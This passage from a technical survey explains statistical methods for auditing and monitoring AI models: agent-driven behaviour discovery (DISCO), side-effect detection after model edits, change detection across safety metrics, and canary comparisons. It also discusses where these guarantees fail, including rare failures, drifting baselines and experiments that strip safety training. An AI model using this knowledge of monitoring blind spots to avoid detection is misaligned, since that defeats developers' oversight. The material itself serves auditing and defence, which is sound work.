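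Suppose the selector proposes that a model helps with more than 10% of requests for forged receipts. In the first round, the model helps with 8 of 30. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of 8 or more (the p-value) would be about 0.0078, and with κ = 0.5 the e-value is 0.5/√0.0078, or about 5.7. In the second round, the model helps with 9 of 30, which gives a p-value of 0.0020 and an e-value of 11.1. The running product is now 63, which exceeds the ceiling of 50 used in the main experiments, so the program would freeze the hypothesis here. Those experiments also had a limit of three rounds, and the program abandoned any hypothesis whose product fell below 0.99.

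In the version with three bins, the selector is told only whether each product is below 0.99, between 0.99 and 50, or at least 50, so the product of 63 is reported as "at least 50". Its only other inputs are the texts of earlier hypotheses and the number of rounds each has had. Its context is cleared before every round, and it is never shown a response from the target model.

### Why the count of hypotheses can mislead

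The proof of e-BH bounds the share of false discoveries by α/K times the sum of the e-values of the true null hypotheses. If K is fixed, each of those e-values adds at most α/K to the bound on average. But if K depends on the data, large e-values may tend to occur with small values of K, and the average ratio of e-value to K can then be too high.

Two fair bets show this. Suppose α is 0.05 and neither of two proposed behaviours is real. The bet on the first pays $20 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise, so its average payout is $1. If it pays, the agent stops and reports a false discovery, because the e-BH threshold with one hypothesis tested is $1/0.05 = $20. If it pays nothing, the agent tests the second behaviour with a bet that pays $40 with probability 2.5%. The threshold for a single discovery is $40 with two hypotheses tested, so a win is again a false discovery. The total chance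 of a false discovery is 5% + 95% × 2.5%, or about 7.4%.

An agent can continue in the same way, with a bet that pays $60 on the third hypothesis, $80 on the fourth and so on. If it tests up to twenty hypotheses, its chance of a false discovery is 16.6%. If the developer had fixed K at 20 from the start, a lone discovery would have required a payout of $400, which only the twentieth bet could provide.

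Coarse bins prevent the agent from timing when it stops testing. With two bins, below $50 and at least $50, the agent can't distinguish a hypothesis with $20 from one with $0, so the number of hypotheses it goes on to test can't depend on the difference. The agent can still see which bets reach $50, and DISCO accounts for those separately.

### The assumptions and the error bound

The main theorem has four assumptions:

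- The developer chooses the ceiling and the maximum number of rounds in advance, and a frozen hypothesis stays frozen.
- The selector learns about the target model's responses only through the bins.
- When a null hypothesis is true, its p-values follow a known distribution, usually uniform between 0 and 1.
- Given the current prompts, the responses don't depend on anything earlier, as in the condition for the stopped e-BH procedure.

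Let K̄ be the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. With two bins, the FDR of DISCO is then at most

α × E_A + K̄ × P_H.

P_H is the probability that the running product of a true null hypothesis reaches the ceiling within the maximum number of rounds. E_A is the largest of the averages found by taking, after each round, the average running product of true null hypotheses that have stayed below the ceiling. A developer can calculate both by simulation before the search begins.

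The proof has two cases. In the first, no true null hypothesis reaches the ceiling. The number of hypotheses tested, K_obs, then gives no information about the exact product of any true null hypothesis beyond its bin. Each true null hypothesis adds at most αE_A/K_obs to the expected share of false discoveries, and there are at most K_obs of them, so the total is at most αE_A. In the second case, at least one true null hypothesis reaches the ceiling. Even if every discovery is then false, this case adds no more than its own probability, which is at most K̄ × P_H.

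The bound depends heavily on the settings. With α = 0.05 and at most 30 hypotheses, Madras and colleagues calculate the following values.

| κ | Ceiling | Maximum rounds | Bins | P_H | E_A | Bound on the FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 3 | 2 | 0.0026 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 10 | 2 | 0.00097 | 0.82 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 3 | 2 | 0.00006 | 1.00 | 0.052 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 3 | 3 | 0.00056 | 5.3 | 0.28 |

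A low ceiling weakens the FDR guarantee because true null hypotheses reach it more often. Adding a third bin also weakens it, because the selector can then pick out true null hypotheses with strong evidence against them so far by chance, and their average product is well above 1. To guarantee an FDR of 0.05, the developer subtracts K̄ × P_H from 0.05, divides by E_A and runs e-BH at the resulting level. With the settings in the last row, that level would be only about 0.0063.

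The experiments used a second bound, calculated after the search from what happened in it. It averages the expected products over all the hypotheses tested, counting those that reached the ceiling as zero. Suppose the agent tested twenty hypotheses, ten reached the ceiling, and the other ten each have an expected product of 0.8. The average is 0.4, so a developer who wants an FDR of 0.1 can run e-BH at 0.25. Ten discoveries then need products of at least 8 each, compared with 30 each if the developer had fixed K at 30 and α at 0.1.

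This bound is conditional on no true null hypothesis reaching the ceiling. In the experiments, the upper limit on the probability of one reaching it averaged 0.041 for text tasks and 0.023 for image tasks. Madras and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as holding with about 97% probability. If every run where a true null reached the ceiling produced only false discoveries, the overall FDR could be about 0.14 for text and 0.12 for images. A developer who needs the overall FDR to stay within 0.1 has to subtract the upper limit on that probability from 0.1 first, as the paper's unconditional version does.

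The least realistic assumption is that the distribution of the p-values is known. If the null hypothesis is a rate of at most 10% and the true rate is 5%, the p-values tend to be larger than uniform ones. For valid p-values with an unknown distribution, the paper gives a fallback bound of α + K̄/e_max, which is above 0.6 with 30 hypotheses and a ceiling of 50. With two bins, this bound is much too pessimistic, because larger p-values make a product less likely to reach the ceiling, and E_A can't exceed 1. With three bins, however, the average product inside the middle bin could be larger than the simulated value.

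Restricting the selector also lets DISCO use the boosted version of e-BH, because the bins make it possible to calculate the e-values' distribution under the null hypothesis.

### Recipes, hedging, cats and symmetry

The researchers ran two text tasks and three image tasks. In the recipe task, the agent looked for dishes whose English recipe is shorter than the French one more than 10% of the time. In the hedging task, it looked for contested topics on which the model used no hedging words in more than 33% of its responses. The image tasks concerned the colour of cats, which hand people use, and whether a model can complete a pattern by mirroring it.

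| Task | Model running the search | Target model | Queries | Queries per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 900 | 30 |
| Hedging | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | 600 | 20 |
| Cats | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 400 | 20 |
| Handedness | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 400 | 20 |
| Symmetry | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 400 | 50 |

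The closest competing method, BUW-eBH, also lets an agent propose hypotheses and return to them. It fixes K at the number of rounds in the budget, so its agent can see every response. The next table gives the average number of true discoveries per run, with the estimated FDR in brackets, for a target FDR of 0.1.

| Task | Investigator agent | Investigator agent with e-BH | BUW-eBH | DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
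| Recipes (Gemini) | 4.3 (0.19) | 3.0 (0.01) | 5.1 (0.00) | 7.7 (0.00) |
| Recipes (GPT-4o) | 3.2 (0.31) | 1.9 (0.05) | 2.4 (0.03) | 3.1 (0.00) |
| Recipes (Claude) | 2.4 (0.45) | 1.1 (0.00) | 3.6 (0.00) | 6.0 (0.00) |
| Hedging | 6.2 (0.14) | 6.2 (0.00) | 6.5 (0.00) | 11.7 (0.01) |
| Cats | 5.4 (0.46) | 4.0 (0.13) | 3.1 (0.00) | 6.5 (0.02) |
| Handedness | 2.9 (0.71) | 1.9 (0.17) | 8.2 (0.00) | 13.2 (0.00) |
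| Symmetry | 2.3 (0.41) | 1.3 (0.00) | 1.0 (0.00) | 1.1 (0.00) |

DISCO made about 60% to 70% more true discoveries than BUW-eBH on average, except on symmetry, where the budget allowed only eight rounds. Two of the discoveries that held up were that the image model draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one, and that it fails to mirror delicate snowflake patterns more than 10% of the time. By contrast, another image model, GPT-image-2, listed dense patterns and dark backgrounds when asked about its weaknesses, but it completed 99 of 100 such patterns correctly in the follow-up test.

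The DISCO results combine the version with three bins and a version that shows the selector the exact products and the responses. The second version needs a different calculation, which sums the exact products below the ceiling and can become useless if one of them is large. The version with three bins made more true discoveries on every task, including 16.6 against 6.8 on hedging, even though its selector had less information, so hiding the responses did no visible harm.

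The FDRs are far below 0.1, which suggests that these tasks were easy because real behaviours were common. On the handedness task, DISCO made more than 13 discoveries per run with a budget of 20 rounds, so most of the hypotheses it tested must have been real. A simpler method, which reports every hypothesis whose product reaches 10, doesn't guarantee FDR control, but its FDR averaged about 0.01 and it made slightly more true discoveries than DISCO on the text tasks. Serious safety failures are likely to be rarer, and in a synthetic experiment where real behaviours were rare, the simpler method exceeded its FDR target while DISCO and BUW-eBH stayed within theirs.

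Counting discoveries also rewards an agent for stating one behaviour in several ways. If it reports ten versions of the same true finding, one false finding becomes a small share of the total. DISCO instructs the selector to avoid trivial variations, but the FDR guarantee doesn't require it to.

None of the tasks involved a rare failure. Each hypothesis is tested on at most 90 prompts (30 per round for up to three rounds), so a failure with a rate of 3% would occur fewer than three times on average. DISCO could find such a failure only if the selector proposed a narrower kind of prompt that triggers it much more often.

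### A fixed list and an endless stream

DISCO grew out of two lines of research. The first is bandit multiple testing, in which the list of hypotheses is fixed but the tester decides which to collect data on next. Each hypothesis is called an arm, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". Xu, Wang and Ramdas, in *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021), keep an e-process for each arm and apply e-BH after every step. The FDR then stays within its limit at any stopping time, whatever rule picks the arms and however their results depend on each other.

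Earlier work on the same problem used p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. Choosing arms based on earlier results makes the p-values depend on each other, even when the arms are independent. So with twenty arms and a 5% limit, the tester would have to run the rule at about 1.4% to be safe. In simulations, the e-value version needed about as many observations as the corrected p-value version, or fewer.

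Xu and colleagues also study the share of real effects that the tester discovers, which is well defined because the list is fixed. They show that, for a particular way of choosing arms, this share reaches 95% or more after enough observations. This result requires independent arms, observations with well-behaved noise, and real effects of at least some minimum size, none of which the FDR guarantee needs.

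Online testing drops the fixed list. Hypotheses arrive one after another, possibly without end, and the tester must decide on each before seeing the next. A method called e-LOND gives the hypothesis at position t the level

αₜ = α × γₜ × (Rₜ₋₁ + 1),

and rejects it if its e-value is at least 1/αₜ. Here Rₜ₋₁ is the number of earlier rejections, and the γ's are weights, fixed in advance, that add up to 1. With α = 0.05 and equal weights for twenty hypotheses, the first rejection needs an e-value of 400 and the second needs 200. These are the e-BH thresholds, but e-LOND can't go back and reject an earlier hypothesis that had 200. It bounds the FDR under any dependence.

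Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, make the levels depend on what the tester has already spent. In their e-LORD method, the level is

αₜ = ωₜ × [α − Σ αⱼ/(Rⱼ₋₁ + 1)] × (Rₜ₋₁ + 1),

where the sum covers all earlier hypotheses. The bracket is the part of the error budget that remains, and ωₜ is the share of it to spend now. Suppose α is 0.05 and the tester always spends a tenth of what remains. The first hypothesis gets a level of 0.005 and needs an e-value of 200. If it fails, 0.045 remains and the second needs 222. If the second succeeds, 0.0405 remains, but the multiplier is now 2, so the third needs only 123.

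The method works because a rejection at position j makes the final number of rejections at least Rⱼ₋₁ + 1. A false rejection therefore adds at most 1/(Rⱼ₋₁ + 1) to the final share of rejections that are false, and the budget already accounts for that amount. The e-value must average at most 1 given all the earlier decisions, which is a stronger condition than e-LOND needs. An agent that tests each new hypothesis on fresh responses can meet this condition, even if it invents the hypothesis after studying everything so far.

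Long searches without discoveries use up the budget, a problem researchers call "alpha-death". In the example, after fifty tests without a discovery, the next hypothesis would need an e-value of about 38,800. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by using a small share of the budget at first, raising the share when a test finds nothing and lowering it after a discovery. Another version of their method gives older decisions less weight, which bounds a modified FDR that focuses on recent discoveries. On counts of New York taxi passengers, e-LORD flagged 47 intervals and e-LOND flagged 33, both with an estimated share of false alarms below the 10% target.

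Madras and colleagues argue that these methods offer little for behaviour discovery, because the budget is finite and all the decisions can wait until it runs out. An agent that can return to a promising hypothesis also has an advantage over one that must decide at once.

### Looking for side effects of a change to a model

The number of hypotheses is no longer a problem if the developer sets it before looking at the data. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) do this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, where they compare a model before and after a change. They group prompts by subject and collect both models' responses to every prompt. For each group, a language model then reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes one hypothesis about how the models differ.

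A second language model tests the hypothesis on new prompts from the same group, which the first model has not seen. It reads one response at a time, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of each model. A rank test then checks whether the scores separate the two models. The researchers apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at 5% to all the hypotheses from one set of prompts. The data affect the wording of each hypothesis but not the number of hypotheses, and the test uses separate data.

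They studied three changes: training a model on a stronger model's reasoning, editing ten facts directly in a model's weights, and trying to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Persona statements (135 hypotheses) | Prompts about people and groups (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
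| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model's responses often drifted into politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits was about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard test that compares the probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change. The model made to forget Harry Potter left factual statements incomplete or got them wrong slightly more often. The scores correctly ordered a pair of responses, one from each model, about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

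A hypothesis that passes the test is useful for telling the models apart, but parts of it may be false. The descriptions tend to combine several differences in one sentence, and the test checks only the combination. At about $0.09 per hypothesis, the method is cheap enough to run after every update, but its fixed groups of prompts limit where it can find a difference. Pope and colleagues suggest adaptive sampling as a next step, but that would bring back the problem DISCO was designed to solve.

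### Can the search stop at its first discovery?

DISCO can stop early if the decision depends only on the bins, for example when the first product reaches the ceiling. The number of hypotheses tested then still reveals nothing about the exact products. Stopping as soon as e-BH reports a discovery brings back the problem with the $20 and $40 bets, because e-BH uses the exact products. BUW-eBH and the bandit methods allow any stopping rule because they fix K in advance, while the online methods decide on each hypothesis as it arrives.

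But DISCO's settings suit a search for many behaviours better than a search for one. If the agent has tested twenty hypotheses and e-BH runs at a level of 0.1, e-BH reports a lone discovery only if its product is at least 200. The program freezes a hypothesis once its product reaches the ceiling of 50, so the product can reach 200 only by jumping there from below 50 in a single round. Boosting and a higher level for e-BH can lower the threshold, but a single strong finding may still go unreported.

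A developer who will block a release after one real failure can use the same rule as for a fixed list of metrics. If the budget allows at most 30 hypotheses, the agent keeps testing until one running product reaches 30/0.05, or 600. This threshold limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The agent can read every response, the method needs no bins, and the p-values need only be valid. The agent still has to fix each hypothesis and its test before collecting data for that test, and it can't reuse old responses as evidence for a new hypothesis.

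### Behaviours that nobody proposed

The FNR counts errors among cleared metrics, and DISCO doesn't clear any. It abandons hypotheses with weak evidence, but only because the agent judged its remaining queries better used on other hypotheses. A developer could bound the FNR for the hypotheses the agent proposes in the same way as for a fixed list of metrics, by fixing K in advance and applying e-BH to a second set of bets, for example against rates of 20% or more.

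A behaviour that the agent never proposed has no data or verdict, so it can't count as a wrongly cleared metric. There is also no natural way to count such behaviours. Forging receipts could be one behaviour, or one for each currency, and any share of missed behaviours would change with the choice. Madras and colleagues similarly call power ill-defined here, because nobody can list the true effects or sample from them. They count true discoveries instead, which lets them compare methods but doesn't show how much any of them missed.

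OpenAI's study of simulated deployments examined a random sample of traffic, so a sensitive enough audit could bound the prevalence of unknown types of misbehaviour. An agent that picks its own prompts doesn't sample traffic at random, so it can't bound prevalence this way.

Planted behaviours give a partial measure of what a search misses. Pope and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, ran their method four times on each, and looked for the persona in the hypotheses that passed. They left out the group of prompts written for that persona. In every run, at least one hypothesis described the persona, and on average 65% of the groups produced such a hypothesis. But they had chosen personas that show clearly in ordinary text, and they warn that their method may miss rare or adversarial failures because it examines typical responses.

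## Watching a released system for changes across many metrics

The procedures in the earlier cases test a model that stays the same throughout. A released system can pass every test and get worse months later, because the developer edits the system prompt or replaces a safety filter, or because users find a new way around the safeguards. The developer then wants to find out quickly which metrics have changed.

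Suppose the developer in the running example scores 100 live conversations an hour on each of twenty metrics. Sequential BH would clear a metric with a 1% failure rate within hours and stop testing it, so it would miss any later change. Continuing the test would help little, because a bettor who starts with $1 at launch and bets on a 3% failure rate keeps losing money while the true rate is 1%. If the rate rises to 3% after thirty days, the bettor needs another three weeks to get back to $1.

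*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) gives each metric its own unknown change time. A declaration that a metric has changed is false if the metric has not changed by the time the developer stops and reports. A premature declaration therefore becomes correct if the metric changes while the declaration still stands. Each metric can change at most once, so the setup does not cover failures that come and go.

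### Why a finite run length forces an FDR of 1

Researchers usually rate a change detector by its average run length, the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that any method with a finite average run length has a worst-case FDR of 1:

1. Suppose no metric ever changes. Every declaration is then false.
2. If the average run length is finite, the first alarm is certain to come eventually. Any chance of waiting forever would make the average infinite.
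3. A developer who stops at the first alarm therefore always ends up with a report in which every declaration is false.
4. The share of false declarations in that report is always 1, so the FDR is 1.

The familywise error rate is 1 for the same reason, and a longer run length only delays the false report. The worst case is a system with nothing wrong, which is an ordinary situation.

A developer could avoid the conflict with a detector that has a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm, but that detector has to become harder to trigger as time passes. Suppose a detector catches a jump from 1% to 3% within a day at least half the time, whenever the jump occurs and whatever came before it. A metric that stays at 1% can also produce the results that trigger the alarm, though with a much smaller probability. It gets a new chance every day, so it will eventually cause a false alarm. A detector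 that stays equally quick forever therefore has a finite run length.

Controlling the FDR at each fixed hour does not solve the problem either. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated a 2013 procedure by Gandy and Lau, which applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to the current data at each moment. With 100 streams that never changed, its FDR was about 5% at the 100th, 200th and 400th observations, as intended, but 91% of runs had at least one false alarm within the first 400 observations.

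### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas's replacement measure, error over patience, divides the error by the expected time spent monitoring. For the FDR, it is

the largest possible value of FDR(τ) / E[τ],

where τ is the time at which the developer stops. The maximum covers all change times and all stopping rules with a finite expected duration. If error over patience is at most α, the FDR is at most α × E[τ] under any of these rules.

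Suppose the developer checks the metrics every hour and chooses α = 0.00001 per hour.

| Expected monitoring time | Hours | Bound on the FDR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 24 | 0.02% |
| 30 days | 720 | 0.7% |
| 1 year | 8,760 | 8.8% |
| 11.4 years | 100,000 | 100% |

The last row also gives the average run length. The FDR is 1 at the first false alarm on a healthy system, so the expected wait for that alarm must be at least 100,000 hours. The conflict remains, because a developer who would wait indefinitely for an alarm still gets no useful bound. But one who stops at the first alarm or after 30 days, whichever comes first, has at most a 0.7% chance of a false report on a healthy system.

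A long average run length does not guarantee that early false alarms are rare. A detector could flip a coin at launch, then raise a false alarm in the first hour on heads or after 200,000 hours on tails. Its average run length would be just over 100,000 hours, but half of all healthy systems would trigger an alarm in the first hour.

The bound also applies to a developer who reacts only when several metrics look bad. Suppose the developer waits for five simultaneous declarations, and at most two metrics ever change. At least three of the five declarations must then be false, so the expected wait is at least 60,000 hours.

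### CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and e-detectors

The bettor who started at launch did badly because of losses from before the change. Two classical methods avoid this by letting the betting start again. Let L be the factor by which one hour's results multiply a bettor's money, and let M be the detector's value, which starts at zero. The updates are:

- CUSUM, from the 1950s: new M = L × max(old M, 1)
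- Shiryaev–Roberts, from the 1960s: new M = L × (old M + 1)

In the Shiryaev–Roberts version, a new bettor arrives every hour with $1, nobody leaves, and M is the total money they hold. In the CUSUM version, M is the amount held by the richest bettor. The table shows one metric whose failure rate rises from 1% to 3% at the start of the fourth hour.

| Hour | Failures in 100 | One bettor since launch | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
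|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | $0.05 | $0.13 | $0.18 |
| 3 | 1 | $0.02 | $0.40 | $0.47 |
| 4 | 3 | $0.08 | $3.73 | $5.48 |
| 5 | 4 | $0.88 | $42.58 | $74.01 |
| 6 | 3 | $3.26 | $158.78 | $279.72 |

While the metric is healthy, each bettor's game is fair or unfavourable, so the total money rises on average by at most the $1 that arrives each hour. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) use this property to define an e-detector in *E-detectors*. An e-detector is a nonnegative running measure of evidence. If nothing has changed, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of time steps up to then. Both methods above are e-detectors. An alarm that sounds when an e-detector reaches b has an average run length of at least b.

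It also has at most a t/b chance of a false alarm in the first t hours, which rules out the coin flip at launch. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves a more general bound, in which t is the expected length of any monitoring period, even one whose length depends partly on the data. Conversely, every alarm that satisfies the general bound is equivalent to some e-detector crossing a threshold.

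E-detectors don't require pass/fail data or a known distribution. Shin and colleagues tracked the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's winning and losing margins over eight seasons, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. They looked for a rise in the average margin from −1 or lower to above 1, with a run length of at least 1,000 games. The detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. A developer could monitor bounded severity scores in the same way.

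### The e-d-BH procedure with hourly checks

Dandapanthula and Ramdas's e-d-BH procedure applies the e-BH rule to e-detectors every hour. With K metrics, it can declare changes in k of them together if each of those k has an e-detector value of at least K/(αk).

The proof is the same as for e-BH, except that the detector for an unchanged metric has an expected value of at most E[τ], the expected monitoring time, instead of 1. The FDR is therefore at most α × E[τ]. The full bound counts only the hours before each metric changes, so it is lower when some metrics change early.

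With hourly checks and α = 0.00001, the thresholds are 5,000 times those of e-BH at 5%. The last two columns estimate how many conversations per metric are needed at a 3% failure rate, based on how fast one bettor's money grows on average.

| Metrics declared together | e-d-BH threshold | Conversations after the change | Conversations in an e-BH test that starts at the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000,000 | 1,100 | 455 |
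| 5 | $400,000 | 980 | 333 |
| 20 | $100,000 | 875 | 228 |

At 100 conversations an hour, the developer would learn of a change in only one metric after about 11 hours. They would learn of a sudden rise to a 20% failure rate in less than an hour, even though the bet is designed for a 3% rate.

The right α depends on how often the developer updates the detectors. If they were updated after every conversation, a new dollar would arrive 100 times an hour, and α would have to be 100 times smaller to give the same protection.

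As with e-BH, the procedure can withdraw a declaration after later results, and the guarantee covers only the declarations in place when the developer stops.

### What the detectors assume about dependence

Metrics can depend on each other under the same condition as in the stopped e-BH procedure. Until a metric changes, its bet must stay fair given everything observed on all the metrics.

Results can also depend on earlier results if the developer knows how they are related. In one simulation, Dandapanthula and Ramdas used counts whose expected value rose with the previous count, and they kept the bets fair by building this relation into them. In another, they assumed only that, before any change, each observation was equally likely to be above or below zero, whatever the earlier observations were, and they bet on its sign.

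Live traffic makes the requirement hard to meet. Suppose users start asking harder questions, and an unchanged model's failure rate on one metric rises from 1% to 2%. The bets are now favourable, and the detector will probably raise an alarm within a few days. Failures have increased, but the alarm doesn't show whether the model has changed. If the assumed 1% was too low from the start, the detector can raise an alarm without any change, and the same mistake on every metric can set off every detector.

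### Alternatives with different guarantees

A developer who wants an ordinary 5% FDR at any stopping time, including the first alarm, can split a single dollar among all the bettors, giving less to later ones, and then apply e-BH directly. The changepoint version of the adaptive audit splits the dollar the same way. A healthy system has at least a 95% chance of never triggering an alarm, so the average run length is infinite.

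Late changes take longer to detect. Suppose the bettor who arrives in hour j gets 1/(j(j + 1)) dollars. A lone change in the first hour takes about 5 hours to detect, compared with 11 for e-d-BH. A change after a year takes about 18 hours, and one after ten years about 22. For this developer, the extra delay seems acceptable in exchange for a bound that doesn't weaken with time. The delay is longer when data are scarce. At 10 conversations an hour, the extra delay for a change after a year is about three days.

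The two approaches can make the same declarations if the developer sets an end date. For example, if the developer splits $1 equally among the bettors of the first 5,000 hours (about seven months) and runs e-BH at 5%, the declarations during that period are the same as those from e-d-BH with α = 0.00001.

Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, instead divide each Shiryaev–Roberts detector by the time elapsed and apply e-BH. Their method, SHEREF, bounds the FDR at each fixed time. This suits a report due on a fixed date, but the guarantee does not extend to stopping at the first alarm. At a 5% FDR level, declaring a change in just one metric on day 30 requires $288,000 instead of $2,000,000. The developer can also add or retire metrics during monitoring, which e-d-BH doesn't cover.

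Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared these methods on 100 independent streams of normally distributed data. In some runs nothing changed, and in others 10 or 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at the 101st observation. They set e-d-BH to keep the FDR below 5% for any stopping time up to the 400th observation. They also tested e-d-Bonferroni, which always uses the threshold that e-d-BH applies to a lone declaration, and separate charts with no correction for the number of streams.

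| Method | Chance of a false alarm by observation 400 | Delay, 10 changes | Delay, 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |
| SHEREF | 5.9% | 77.1 | 68.3 |
| Separate charts | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |

The delay is the average number of observations after the change until the method declares at least 80% of the changed streams at the same time. Separate charts were fastest but raised a false alarm in almost every healthy run. SHEREF was faster than e-d-BH. Its FDR was 0.15% at the 400th observation but slightly over 5% when the researchers stopped at the first alarm. The bets in all four methods used the true size of the shift, which a developer would rarely know.

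Identifying which metrics changed takes longer than detecting that something changed. In a simulation where 25 of 50 streams shifted, a method that pools evidence from all the streams raised an alarm after 8 observations on average, compared with 27 for e-d-BH at a similar run length. A developer who would withdraw the update no matter which metric changed could use a pooled alarm first and look for the cause afterwards.

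### Canary releases at Netflix

Software companies often avoid the problem of an unknown change time by comparing two versions side by side. In a canary test, a small, randomly chosen group of devices gets the new version while a control group keeps the old one. Data from both groups arrive in real time, and if the new version performs worse, the company stops the release before most users receive it. Michael Lindon, a statistician at Netflix, described the practice in *ERCIM News* in 2026.

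One canary test may monitor hundreds of metrics, such as loading times and interruptions to playback, which depend on each other in complicated ways. A newer kind of metric is a language model's score for the quality of AI-generated output. Lindon recommends e-processes because engineers watch the results continuously, and e-BH because it bounds the false discovery rate under any dependence between the metrics. Lindon doesn't report how often these tests raise false alarms or miss real faults.

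*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports results for individual metrics at Netflix. One update lengthened the wait between pressing play and seeing the video, and the sequential test detected the problem after about 65 seconds. In another case, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method, designed for a single look at the data, would have taken 30 minutes or more. Engineers had been running that method repeatedly to catch faults sooner, which produced too many false alarms.

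Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions instead of averages, because an update can leave the average wait unchanged while making the longest waits longer. The same concern applies to severity scores, since a few extreme failures may matter more than the average.

The approach is widely used. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, a 2024 paper on comparing event rates, reports that a large streaming company monitors all its active A/B tests this way, and that one test detected a rise in calls to customer service. Meta's deployment checks, described in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), and Google's canary service also compare a test group with a control group.

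### How a control group removes the unknown change time

The developer knows when the new version starts running, so the test doesn't have to estimate when the change happened. The null hypothesis for each metric is that the new version is no worse than the old one under the same conditions, which is either true or false from the first observation. Each metric therefore needs only one bettor, with none added later. The test ends when the developer completes or aborts the rollout, and e-BH keeps the FDR below 5% even if the developer stops at the first alarm.

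The control group also deals with shifts in traffic. Suppose each conversation is randomly assigned to one of the two versions with equal probability. If the versions are equally safe, each failure is equally likely to come from either one, however common failures are that day. A bettor can multiply the money by 1.5 when a failure comes from the new version and by 0.5 when it comes from the old one. Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* develops sequential tests for comparing counts of software errors between versions when conditions change over time.

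If the new version fails three times as often as the old one, it produces three-quarters of the failures, and a lone metric reaches the e-BH threshold of $400 after about 46 failures. With failure rates of 1% and 3%, that takes about 2,300 conversations, half of them on the new version. A test against a 1% limit needs only 455 conversations, but it requires knowing the normal failure rate.

A smaller canary exposes fewer people. If only 1% of conversations go to the new version and the bettor adjusts the odds, detection takes about 470 conversations on that version instead of about 1,150. But the developer has to score about 47,000 conversations in total.

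### What a comparison of two model versions would need

A developer would have to keep the old model running beside the new one and assign users to them at random. Everything outside the update, such as tools and filters, should be the same for both. The same grader should score both models' replies without being told which model wrote them, and any change to the grader should apply to both groups at once.

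The bets also have to count the same unit that the developer randomly assigns. If the developer assigns users rather than conversations, one persistent user can cause many failures on the same version. Twenty failures in a row from one user of the new version would multiply the bettor's money by more than 3,000. Counting only each user's first failure on a metric keeps the bet fair. Assigning each conversation separately would also work if the models keep no memory between conversations.

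Some outcomes, such as complaints or the results of human review, arrive late, and a new model can change both how many there are and how soon they arrive. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, prove that the standard sequential argument then fails for the difference between the groups given the old and new models, whatever record of information the analyst uses. The argument does work for each group separately, so they calculate an interval for each group that stays valid over time and combine the two. These intervals are approximate and rely on large samples. They describe what has happened so far and do not predict which version will look better later.

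The largest obstacle is that serious failures are rare. Netflix collects playback data from enough devices to find a bug in seconds. But suppose a failure occurs once per 100,000 conversations with the old model and three times per 100,000 with the new one. If conversations are split evenly between the models, it takes about 2.3 million of them to collect 46 failures. For the most serious harms, a developer can't wait for dozens of failures among real users.

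For such metrics, the developer can run both models on the same test prompts before release. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents an e-process for this comparison. One scoring function rates both models' responses, and a small neural network learns from earlier scores how to bet on the difference. The developer can set a tolerance so that small differences don't count.

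Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models in stages and tested ten altered versions of each for toxic language, with the test's tolerance set to zero. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 responses, and it needed fewer responses to detect larger changes. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. But this version of the test looks for any difference in the scores, so an alarm can also mean the new model is safer.

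Confirming that an update is acceptable takes more data than catching a bad one. Lindon and colleagues end a test once they can show that any remaining difference is too small to matter. With their method, showing that two score distributions differ by no more than two percentage points at any score can take about 88,000 observations per group at 95% confidence, even if the data are checked only once.

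Lindon suggests that when a canary fails, an AI agent could read the code changes, propose an explanation, edit the code and run another canary, repeating this until it finds the cause. Each experiment would depend on earlier results, so Lindon recommends online FDR methods, which are designed for hypotheses that arrive one after another, to stop the agent from building on false discoveries.

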